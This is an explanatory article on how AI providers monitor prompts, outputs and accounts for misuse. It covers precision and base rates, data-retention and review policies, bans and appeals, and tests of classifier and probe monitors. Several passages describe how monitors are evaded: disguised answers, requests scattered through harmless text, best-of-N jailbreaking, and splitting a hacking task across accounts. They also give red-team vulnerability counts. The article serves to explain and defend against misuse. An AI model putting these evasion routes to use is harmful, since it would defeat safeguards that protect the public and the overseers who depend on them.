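# How AI providers monitor prompts, outputs and accounts for misuse

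## What there is to monitor, and how a monitor's errors are counted

Misuse monitoring means finding people who use an AI model for things its provider forbids, such as fraud, hacking, weapons development or the sexual exploitation of children. Providers include OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT; Anthropic, which runs Claude; and Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services rent models to other businesses. They examine what users type, what the models answer and how accounts are used over time.

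Providers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they restrict who may use the riskiest capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the industry body's member AI developers, treats detection as a separate layer beside these safeguards. A refusal stops only one answer, and the person can still rephrase the request, open a new conversation or come back under another name.

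Most published figures about monitoring are rates. Two rates that look alike can measure different things, such as messages versus accounts or alarms versus bans.

### From login to answer

Suppose someone logs in to a chat service, attaches a file of email addresses and asks for a script that sends a personalised email to each one. The login ties the request to an account. The typed request and the file make up the prompt, and the script the model writes is the output. If the model can use tools, the output also includes what it does with them, such as running the script.

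The prompt shows what the person asked for, but not whether the model refused or what it supplied. In this case the prompt also reveals little about the person's intent, since a club secretary and a fraudster would type the same words.

The output shows what the person got, but it can be impossible to interpret without the prompt. In the Anthropic study *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could make a model disguise its answer. The disguised text looked harmless to a classifier (a model trained to score text for a defined kind of harm) that read only the output. The researchers addressed this by scoring the exchange, meaning the prompt and output together, though an exchange still leaves out everything that came before and after it.

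The rest of the conversation supplies some of that context. The email script would look different if the person had asked three messages earlier for a notice in the style of a bank's fraud department. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in one set of tests on self-harm and violence, harmful intent is typically not clear from any single message but can be clear from the wider conversation. A single conversation still doesn't show what the same person did in others.

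An account's record brings its prompts and outputs together, so it shows repetition. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site's design or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A single click looks the same in both cases, but the pattern of use over many clicks may differ.

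But an account does not show who is typing. Several people may share a login, and a business may serve thousands of customers through one API key, the credential that lets its software send requests to the model. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* invites such businesses to pass along an identifier for each end user, hashed (scrambled into a code) to protect privacy, but does not require it. Microsoft offers its customers a report on potentially abusive end users, which also depends on the user information those customers send.

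One person can also hold many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a coordinating program splits a hacking task into pieces and gives each piece to a model under a different account, described as ordinary engineering work, so that each transcript looks benign. Comparing a group of accounts can reveal the shared purpose, but similarity alone does not prove that the same people control them, since a dozen similar requests may come from one gang or from students in one university course.

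The largest unit to monitor is all traffic. Anthropic's Clio system summarises conversations from many users and clusters them. The clusters show how common a kind of use is and can reveal patterns nobody had thought to look for, but they provide little information about any one person.

To monitor anything larger than a single exchange, a provider must keep some information from earlier requests, though not necessarily their text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Amazon's service for renting out models, describes a system that looks for recurring behaviour in the classifiers' results and does not store prompts or outputs.

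### Blocking in real time and reviewing afterwards

Some monitors run while the user waits. When an Anthropic classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Amazon rejects a request if it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested scores the output in batches as the model generates it, so the system can cut an answer off partway.

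Real-time checks have to be fast and use little compute because they run on all traffic. Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Reviewing activity afterwards allows more time and context, so a slower model or a person can go through weeks of an account's activity. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can use stored logs to find patterns that real-time detection missed. But storing logs reduces privacy, since they include the conversations of people who did nothing wrong. Later review also happens after the user has the answer, so Brown and colleagues require their own monitor to detect attacks in real time, before they succeed. After a later review, the provider can still close the account before the next attempt.

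Providers generally monitor both individual exchanges and patterns across an account, and use the results of the first in the second. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes classifiers that score each prompt and output, followed by a second system that looks at how often a customer's traffic scores as harmful, how severe the content is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate, for example because of repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. For its Astra model, OpenAI combines trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also acknowledges that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

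### Flags, violations and actions

A flag is a monitor's mark on an item, and it becomes a finding of misuse only after further review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this review for possible violence. Trained staff read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They may dismiss it, pass it up for closer review or decide that it breaks the rules, and only the last of these makes it a violation. OpenAI may then disable the account and the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. The company uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

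At Microsoft, an AI model may do the first review, and an employee may step in when the model's confidence is too low or its review is unavailable. Microsoft then emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. Amazon says that no human reads prompts or outputs. It may write to the account holder with questions, and it may suspend access if the holder does not answer or will not comply.

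Bans are also less common than other actions. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a detection in ChatGPT typically leads to a warning or a blocked answer, and to a ban only for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". So one persistent user might generate 300 flags, 40 confirmed violations and a single ban, and nobody could calculate the other two counts from any one of them.

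The word "flag" can mean two things when a provider uses a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier flagged about 10% of traffic. Those flags only sent the traffic to the second classifier, and users would not have noticed them.

### Recall, false positives and the base rate

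A monitor can miss misuse, and it can flag harmless traffic. Recall is the share of misuse that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags. A tester can measure both on examples already known to be misuse or harmless.

A classifier usually produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 100%.

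Someone who has a flag in front of them needs a third number, the chance that this flag is real. Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse, and it depends on the users as much as on the monitor. If misuse is rare, even a small error rate on the enormous mass of harmless traffic yields more false flags than there are misusers to find. The share of all traffic that is real misuse is the base rate, and the four quantities fit together like this:

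precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the monitor correctly flags. The denominator adds the share that it wrongly flags, so it equals the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags.

In an example with invented figures, a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of these and misses 100. Its false positive rate is 0.05%, so it also flags about 50,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless conversations. Only 900 of the roughly 50,900 flagged conversations are harmful, which is a precision of about 1.8%.

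Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matters:

| Invented case, 100 million conversations | True flags | False flags (rounded) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.005% | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| Base rate rises to 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 64% |

Perfect recall would barely improve precision. On a test set in which half the examples are harmful, the original monitor would have a precision above 99.9%. A precision figure from a test is therefore almost useless for judging performance on live traffic unless the base rate is given with it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, accounts for this by calculating precision at a stated base rate, using the formula above.

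Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same argument to alarms for computer break-ins. He assumed a small network that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that the person on duty would quickly learn to ignore such a system, but he did not test this.

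Base rates also differ between harms. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a detection system for a platform where roughly 5% of accounts were abusive, and says the share of accounts linked to child sexual abuse offenders is probably orders of magnitude smaller. A monitor accurate enough to find the abusive accounts could still be useless for finding those offenders.

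In the invented example, a reviewer would open about 57 flagged conversations to find one real case. At five minutes each, the 50,900 flags would take more than 4,200 hours to review, and reviewers would spend most of that time reading the private conversations of innocent people. A second monitor can filter the flags before human review. If it kept 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 1,310 conversations, of which 810 would be real cases, a precision of 62%. Overall recall would fall to 81%, because each monitor would miss some real cases.

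How much precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. Refusing one answer to each of 50,000 people who asked something harmless is a nuisance, but banning them or giving their names to the police would be indefensible.

A monitor's false positive rate per account can be much higher than its rate per conversation. Suppose the same monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and an innocent user has 1,000 conversations in a year. If the errors are independent, that user has about a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Brown and colleagues use different units for their two main figures. They count a whole attack campaign as caught if the monitor stops any one harmful request in it, but they count false positives per harmless conversation. Both choices are sensible, but the two figures cannot go straight into the formula.

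The flag rate, the share of exchanges a monitor flags, is the easiest figure for companies to publish and the easiest to misread. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, which is effectively a ceiling on its false positive rate. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, the share of harmful exchanges the monitor catches, because a monitor that flagged one exchange in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate.

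Recall on live traffic is the hardest of these numbers to measure, because it requires finding the misuse that the monitor missed. Someone would have to read unflagged traffic, which Sumers and colleagues consider impractical at this scale and a potential privacy problem.

### Where the evidence comes from

Providers' own documents describe what they scan and who reviews it, but seldom include measurements. In controlled tests, researchers know which items are harmful, so they can calculate recall and the false positive rate, at least for the attacks they thought to try. Studies of live traffic provide evidence about the base rate. Case reports from providers' investigators show how particular misusers worked and how the company noticed them, but necessarily leave out everyone who escaped notice. Cases in which a user discussed violence are relevant to the later question of whether the company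 should have told the police.

Providers mostly publish counts of the actions they have taken. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts from July to December 2024, receiving 36,000 appeals and overturning 1,500 bans. Readers cannot tell from these totals how many flags led to the bans or how many misusers kept their accounts. The law can require a company to disclose information it would rather not publish, but the requirement covers only what the law specifies. OpenAI's 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, covers the moderation of particular features and the ChatGPT accounts that the company terminated for content-related violations.

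## What providers' documents say they scan, store and review

Providers' terms, help pages and technical manuals mostly list what a company may do, not how often or how well it does it. They are more useful on limits, such as how long a company can keep a conversation and which employees can open it.

AWS changed these limits in 2026, and whether Amazon stores a customer's Bedrock prompts now depends on the model. In April, AWS still promised that nobody would read or store prompts and outputs on Bedrock, but by November it had dropped that general assurance. Bedrock now keeps all traffic to Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff may read some of it. Older Claude models keep the old terms. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose traffic Amazon does not retain.

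### Scanning

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and other automated systems, along with user reports as another source of leads. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in steps before answering. A blocklist is a set of forbidden items, such as words or web addresses. The list does not show which methods cover which products, or whether each method scans all traffic.

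Hash-matching finds images already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* describes how the company uses it. When a user sends an image to one of Anthropic's own services, the company computes a perceptual hash, a short code derived from how the picture looks. It compares this hash with a database of hashes of known CSAM from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). If it finds a match, Anthropic sends NCMEC information about the input and the account. It also notifies the user, who can write back to contest an error.

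A newly made image has no code in the database, so a provider needs a classifier to find it. OpenAI released one to selected partner companies in November 2026. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), it flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones, and a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive. The second result follows from the first, because catching the same number with about half as many flags nearly doubles that likelihood. Neither figure measures recall, the share of all abusive images that the classifier catches.

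Google's cloud service uses classifiers too, like Microsoft's and Amazon's. The three differ mainly in what they do once a classifier finds something.

### Storage and human review

The table compares the storage rules that OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS apply to business customers with those in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models for which Anthropic requires storage. Microsoft's wording dates from May 2026 and the rest from November.

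| Service | Text stored for abuse monitoring | Who may read it | Who can be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | All, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI staff, if flagged | Approved customers |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | All, normally 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | Some customers, for Fable only and for a limited time |
| Google, most of its own models | Prompts that need investigation, up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Customers with a Master Agreement |
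| Google, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All, up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, if flagged | Projects that the model's maker approves |
| Microsoft, including OpenAI models on Azure | A sample, after signs of abuse; no period given | Authorised Microsoft staff, if AI review is not enough | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team |
| Amazon, Claude Fable | All, up to 30 days | AWS staff | Some customers, until 31 December 2026 |
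| Amazon, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems only | Approved customers |

Most of these periods have exceptions. OpenAI can keep its logs for longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. On its consumer plans, Anthropic normally removes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. But if an automated classifier flags the chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* Anthropic applies the same periods to its business products.

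An automated flag triggers those two years of storage, and the policy does not require a person to confirm it first. If most flags for a rare harm are false, as in the invented example above, most of the conversations kept because of them belong to people who did nothing wrong. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy also exempts flagged conversations from its promise not to train models on users' text, so Anthropic may train on them to improve its detection of misuse.

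Google has tightened its rules in stages. In August 2025 it kept suspicious prompts on its Vertex AI service for up to 30 days, and customers could use a form to request an exemption. A year later Google had raised the limit to 90 days but still offered the form. The November 2026 wording no longer mentions the form. Customers with a Master Agreement, a separately negotiated contract, are still exempt by default, so the longer storage applies to those who signed up under Google's standard online terms.

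Microsoft gives the fullest account of how its staff get access to customers' text. An AI model reviews text first, and Microsoft does not store text for that review. Text for human review goes into a separate store in the customer's region. Reviewers can open it only if the system has flagged it or if it belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval each time. For models running in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there. Microsoft's description of its data handling does not give a maximum storage period.

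Amazon's two current descriptions differ on what people may review, which matters to customers with confidential material. Its abuse detection page says people may review Fable traffic that a classifier has flagged, while its data retention page says they may review any request.

### Why the strongest models have stricter rules

Anthropic introduced compulsory storage on 9 June 2026 for Fable, Mythos and any later models it judges similarly capable. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Any single version may look like an oddly worded question, but the series is hard to mistake for ordinary use. Anthropic makes the same argument about state-sponsored espionage and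 data extortion.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These are reasonable protections against employees reading conversations out of curiosity. Outsiders cannot independently verify them, although eligible organisations can request their own access logs.

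The requirement also applies when a customer rents the model through another company, which caused some confusion about who holds the data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Bedrock customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. For every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside Amazon's systems. Amazon now stores and reviews the data itself, without passing any content to Anthropic.

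It is less clear who can see customers' data on Google's cloud. Google tells customers they must enable sharing of their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic tells them the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data there. Neither company says whether Anthropic's employees can see it.

### Zero data retention

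Some business customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider will not keep prompts or outputs after returning the answer. Classifiers still scan each exchange as it happens, but the provider cannot go back to the text later or compare one request with another.

Exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) vary so much that the term has no fixed meaning. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible CSAM, because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic's exception is far wider. Its *API and data retention* allows it to keep any flagged chat or session for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon labeled "Cyber Permissive", Google stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days in the customer's cloud environment. Google considers this consistent with ZDR for customers with a Master Agreement, because its staff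 have no right to read the logs.

Microsoft's nearest equivalent, modified abuse monitoring, ends storage and human review but not automated review. If automated review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft considers applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria for advanced models. An approved customer can confirm that storage is off by checking the ContentLogging setting in its account.

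OpenAI's approved customers are responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for a particular customer and model. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may store and read content that its classifiers flag, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which protects honest customers but would also warn a dishonest one.

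### The privacy objection

Prompts can contain health records, financial data and unpublished research. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argued that compulsory storage conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI had a commercial reason to argue this. Its main rival, Anthropic, had just begun to require 30 days of storage, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) noted.

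OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some misuse is visible only across several interactions. To detect it, OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026 and now includes among the options for API customers. The customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores it under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal.

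This addresses the concern about employees reading confidential material, but it makes mistakes harder to find. A reviewer who sees only "cyber attack, high severity" cannot tell a criminal from a company testing its own defences. Honest customers have good reason to send the evidence that would clear them, but dishonest ones will send nothing, so OpenAI must then decide from the alert alone. OpenAI also needs customers' help to measure the system's precision on live traffic, because somebody has to read the flagged text to know whether the flag was right.

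Anthropic similarly planned to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, Anthropic allows eligible organisations to use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications, and can withdraw this permission from organisations that misuse it.

A provider can also keep the classifiers' scores and delete the text, as Amazon described doing in April. The scores are enough to identify an account that triggers the same classifier every day. They don't help find misuse that the classifiers weren't looking for at the time, because the provider can no longer read the old requests.

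These alternatives are for organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the new system does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, which ZDR never covered either. Anthropic also excludes its consumer plans from ZDR. Individual users therefore have to accept the standard terms, even when they ask about an illness, and cannot negotiate over who reads their prompts as a company with a legal department can.

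### Identity checks and trusted access

OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age and may deactivate the account of anyone who does not. An identity check makes it harder for a banned person to return under a new name, but it reveals little about what a person intends to do, and a criminal may be able to use someone else's documents.

Limits on devices and payment cards serve a similar purpose without requiring users to give their names. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that around 2 November OpenAI began to restrict how many paid accounts could share one device or card. This makes it more expensive to spread an attack over many accounts, but it can also affect families who share a computer.

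Providers approve users in advance for the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. It sells everyone Fable, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology. Approval can also bring closer monitoring. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved users access to certain Claude models for security work, and on Google's cloud all their prompts and outputs go into a 30-day log. This requirement doesn't apply to other users of the same models.

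Microsoft, by contrast, lets the customers it knows best apply for less monitoring. Both approaches make some sense. A security researcher's work looks like an attack, so a provider that permits it may want a record, while a bank with a long-standing contract is an unlikely attacker and has secrets to protect. But approval applies to an organisation, so it offers little protection against a rogue employee or a stolen login.

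### Warnings, suspensions, bans and appeals

For some violations, OpenAI first warns the user and sets a deadline for changing their behaviour. It may deactivate the account if they don't. It can also limit access to a product or stop a user from sharing particular content. When choosing a response, OpenAI considers how serious the violation is, whether the user has broken the rules before and what the law requires.

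On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a 24-hour account suspension for anyone who asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children. The user also sees a warning screen that directs them to specialised support. Repeat offenders risk losing their account permanently. A user suspended by mistake loses access for a day and may find the accusation distressing.

A suspension can affect users whom the provider does not suspect of misuse. OpenAI temporarily suspends accounts when it thinks someone else has broken into them, so a total for suspensions could include victims of account theft as well as offenders. If Google or Amazon suspends a business customer over one user's behaviour, every other user of that company's product may also lose the service.

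A user who appeals can submit more information, and OpenAI promises to reverse the penalty if the appeal succeeds. Under its rules, OpenAI "may" give the user its reasons when it imposes the penalty, but it does not guarantee an explanation. In early November 2026 many users complained online that they had lost their accounts, and some said they had received no notice. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one subscriber banned for an alleged link to a previously closed account. The subscriber denied ever having another account, appealed, and was refused about an hour later. Another subscriber belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and protected his account with a physical security key. OpenAI's support staff directed him to the appeals form without giving a reason for the ban.

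These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have broken the rules. OpenAI published neither the number of bans nor a common cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bans were justified or came from a faulty detector. Providers do sometimes ban users by mistake. 机器之心 also described a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned for "Cyber Abuse" after he did some reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). Eleven days later, OpenAI restored his account, apologised and told him that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. Anthropic reports that 42,000 of its bans were overturned on appeal in the first half of 2026.

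### Models on the user's own hardware

All of this monitoring depends on requests passing through a provider's computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model. The prompts and outputs then stay on that person's machine, and the developer has no log to search and no account to suspend. The person can also leave out any classifier the developer recommends.

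A cloud company that hosts a model with public weights can still monitor the customers who use it. Amazon stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for 30 days but exempts the gpt-oss models, whose weights are public. It gives no reason, but storing this traffic would probably achieve little, since a customer who lost access could download the same model and continue in private.

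## Controlled tests of monitors that read a single exchange

Providers' documents seldom show how much misuse their monitors miss. In controlled tests, researchers measure this by running a monitor on labelled examples or by paying people to get past it. Companies have published results from such tests of monitors for child sexual abuse images, weapons questions and hacking.

### Known images and new ones

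Hash-matching for known CSAM uses perceptual hashes because an ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Perceptual hashes from software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a known image, so they can still identify it, as OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains.

The method also depends on which list the provider uses. OpenAI uses a library from Thorn, which builds child-protection technology, and images that its own child safety team has flagged. NCMEC offers several lists, including one of AI-generated material.

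Developers have two ways to build classifiers that detect new, uncatalogued child abuse images. Some train them on real abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most countries, so they need help from an organisation with lawful access. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press warns that this combination can miss abuse images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

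OpenAI trained the classifier it released in November 2026 on real cases, with NCMEC's help. The 48% drop in flagged images mentioned above was an estimate from images that users had uploaded, with OpenAI's existing tool as the comparison. Some early partners tested the classifier too, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives three of their results:

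- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- At SafetyKit, the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

Only the last figure measures recall, and it covers one type of image. The 72% measures precision, so it depends on how common CSAM was among fal's images and how strictly fal defined "high-confidence". The ban figure depends partly on what invideo AI considers worth a ban. A company choosing a classifier could not use these three figures to predict its own results.

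OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a developer trained a model and how it performed in tests. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call it the first of its kind in child safety. The card shows that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed images tagged as showing Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often. If the test images resemble those the classifier scans in use, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

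A single recall figure for all children would have hidden this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that competing developers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. They also note that US racial categories do not measure appearance, which makes the cause of the gap harder to work out.

### Reading the prompt, the answer or both

An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer. OpenAI uses both in its ChatGPT image generator. A monitor examines all the text and images sent to the tool, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Chat services usually show text as the model writes it, so an output classifier for text has to update its score as the answer grows and be able to stop the answer partway.

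Training a classifier takes many labelled examples, and few companies have thousands of real conversations about nerve agents. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic conversations. The developers write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with, and language models generate example conversations to match. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model with public weights, instead receives the written policy together with the content it has to judge, so whoever runs it can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

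Anthropic's first system, from 2025, paired an input classifier with an output classifier. It required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of live traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues tested this design again, they found two weaknesses. Attackers could hide a forbidden request from the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text, and the disguised answers described earlier got past the output classifier.

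Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 as it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Both losses are substantial, but the difference between them suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

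Anthropic built the exchange classifier to address both weaknesses. It scores the prompt alone, then scores it again together with the answer as each new batch of words arrives. A request split into scattered parts often becomes recognisable once the model starts combining them. Anthropic did not need to train a new classifier, because its existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. The input classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the system cost about 50% more to run than the previous one.

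Anthropic compared the designs by paying red-teamers to break them. The red-teamers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for one method that would make the protected model answer all of them. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. Language models graded each answer against a checklist based on what a model without safeguards had written. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half of that model's score. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

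Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design, four of which worked on all eight questions. The testers estimated that those four took an average of 27 hours to find. They found two in the exchange classifier, and the one that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find.

### How a probe works

An exchange classifier is a second language model reading over the first one's shoulder, and it has to process every word again. A probe avoids this by using numbers that the first model has already computed. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

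z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here ψ(t) is a single list of the activations from all layers at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The raw score z(t) can be any number. The second line converts it to p(t), the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, so a raw score of 0 corresponds to 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation it takes to monitor activations with Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model which they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. One multiplication and one addition per activation comes to about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate monitor as small as Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

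The score for a single token is unreliable, since one odd word can produce a spike and the system would cut off a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over the latest M tokens:

s(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)) / M

A window of 16 tokens worked best. Shorter windows and much longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average, in which each new score gets a fixed share of the weight and the previous average gets the rest. This has nearly the same effect, and the system has to store only one number between tokens.

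The labels cause another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry, and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Under ordinary training, the shared paragraph would count as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, which would push its score towards 50%. The researchers avoid this by giving each token's error a weight that depends on its score:

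w(t) = e^(s(t)/τ) / (sum of e^(s(u)/τ) over all tokens u in the exchange)

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Low-scoring tokens have almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large weight. This matches how the system works, since a single flag ends the answer.

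The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in its training data. Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse without the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

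Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to report the result, which inflates it. The effect was probably small, because a plain average of the scores from the probe and the larger classifier did almost as well.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

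Anthropic put these parts together in the system it described in January 2026. A probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so the classifier's more careful assessment outweighs the probe's alarm. If the probe's score were much higher, the final score would be positive even with the same −4 from the classifier.

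An earlier version of the cascade used a small language model for the first stage. That model accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it ran on all traffic. It also escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage, compared with about 5.5% for the probe. Replacing the model with the probe cut the cost of the whole system about eightfold. The earlier cascade had itself cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from newer, more efficient models and software rather than from the cascade design.

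From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic in "shadow" mode, in which it scored exchanges without blocking any. It would have refused 0.05% of those exchanges. Anthropic also had red-teamers attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no attack that succeeded on all eight questions.

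The table sets the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested side by side.

| System | Model protected | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
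| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
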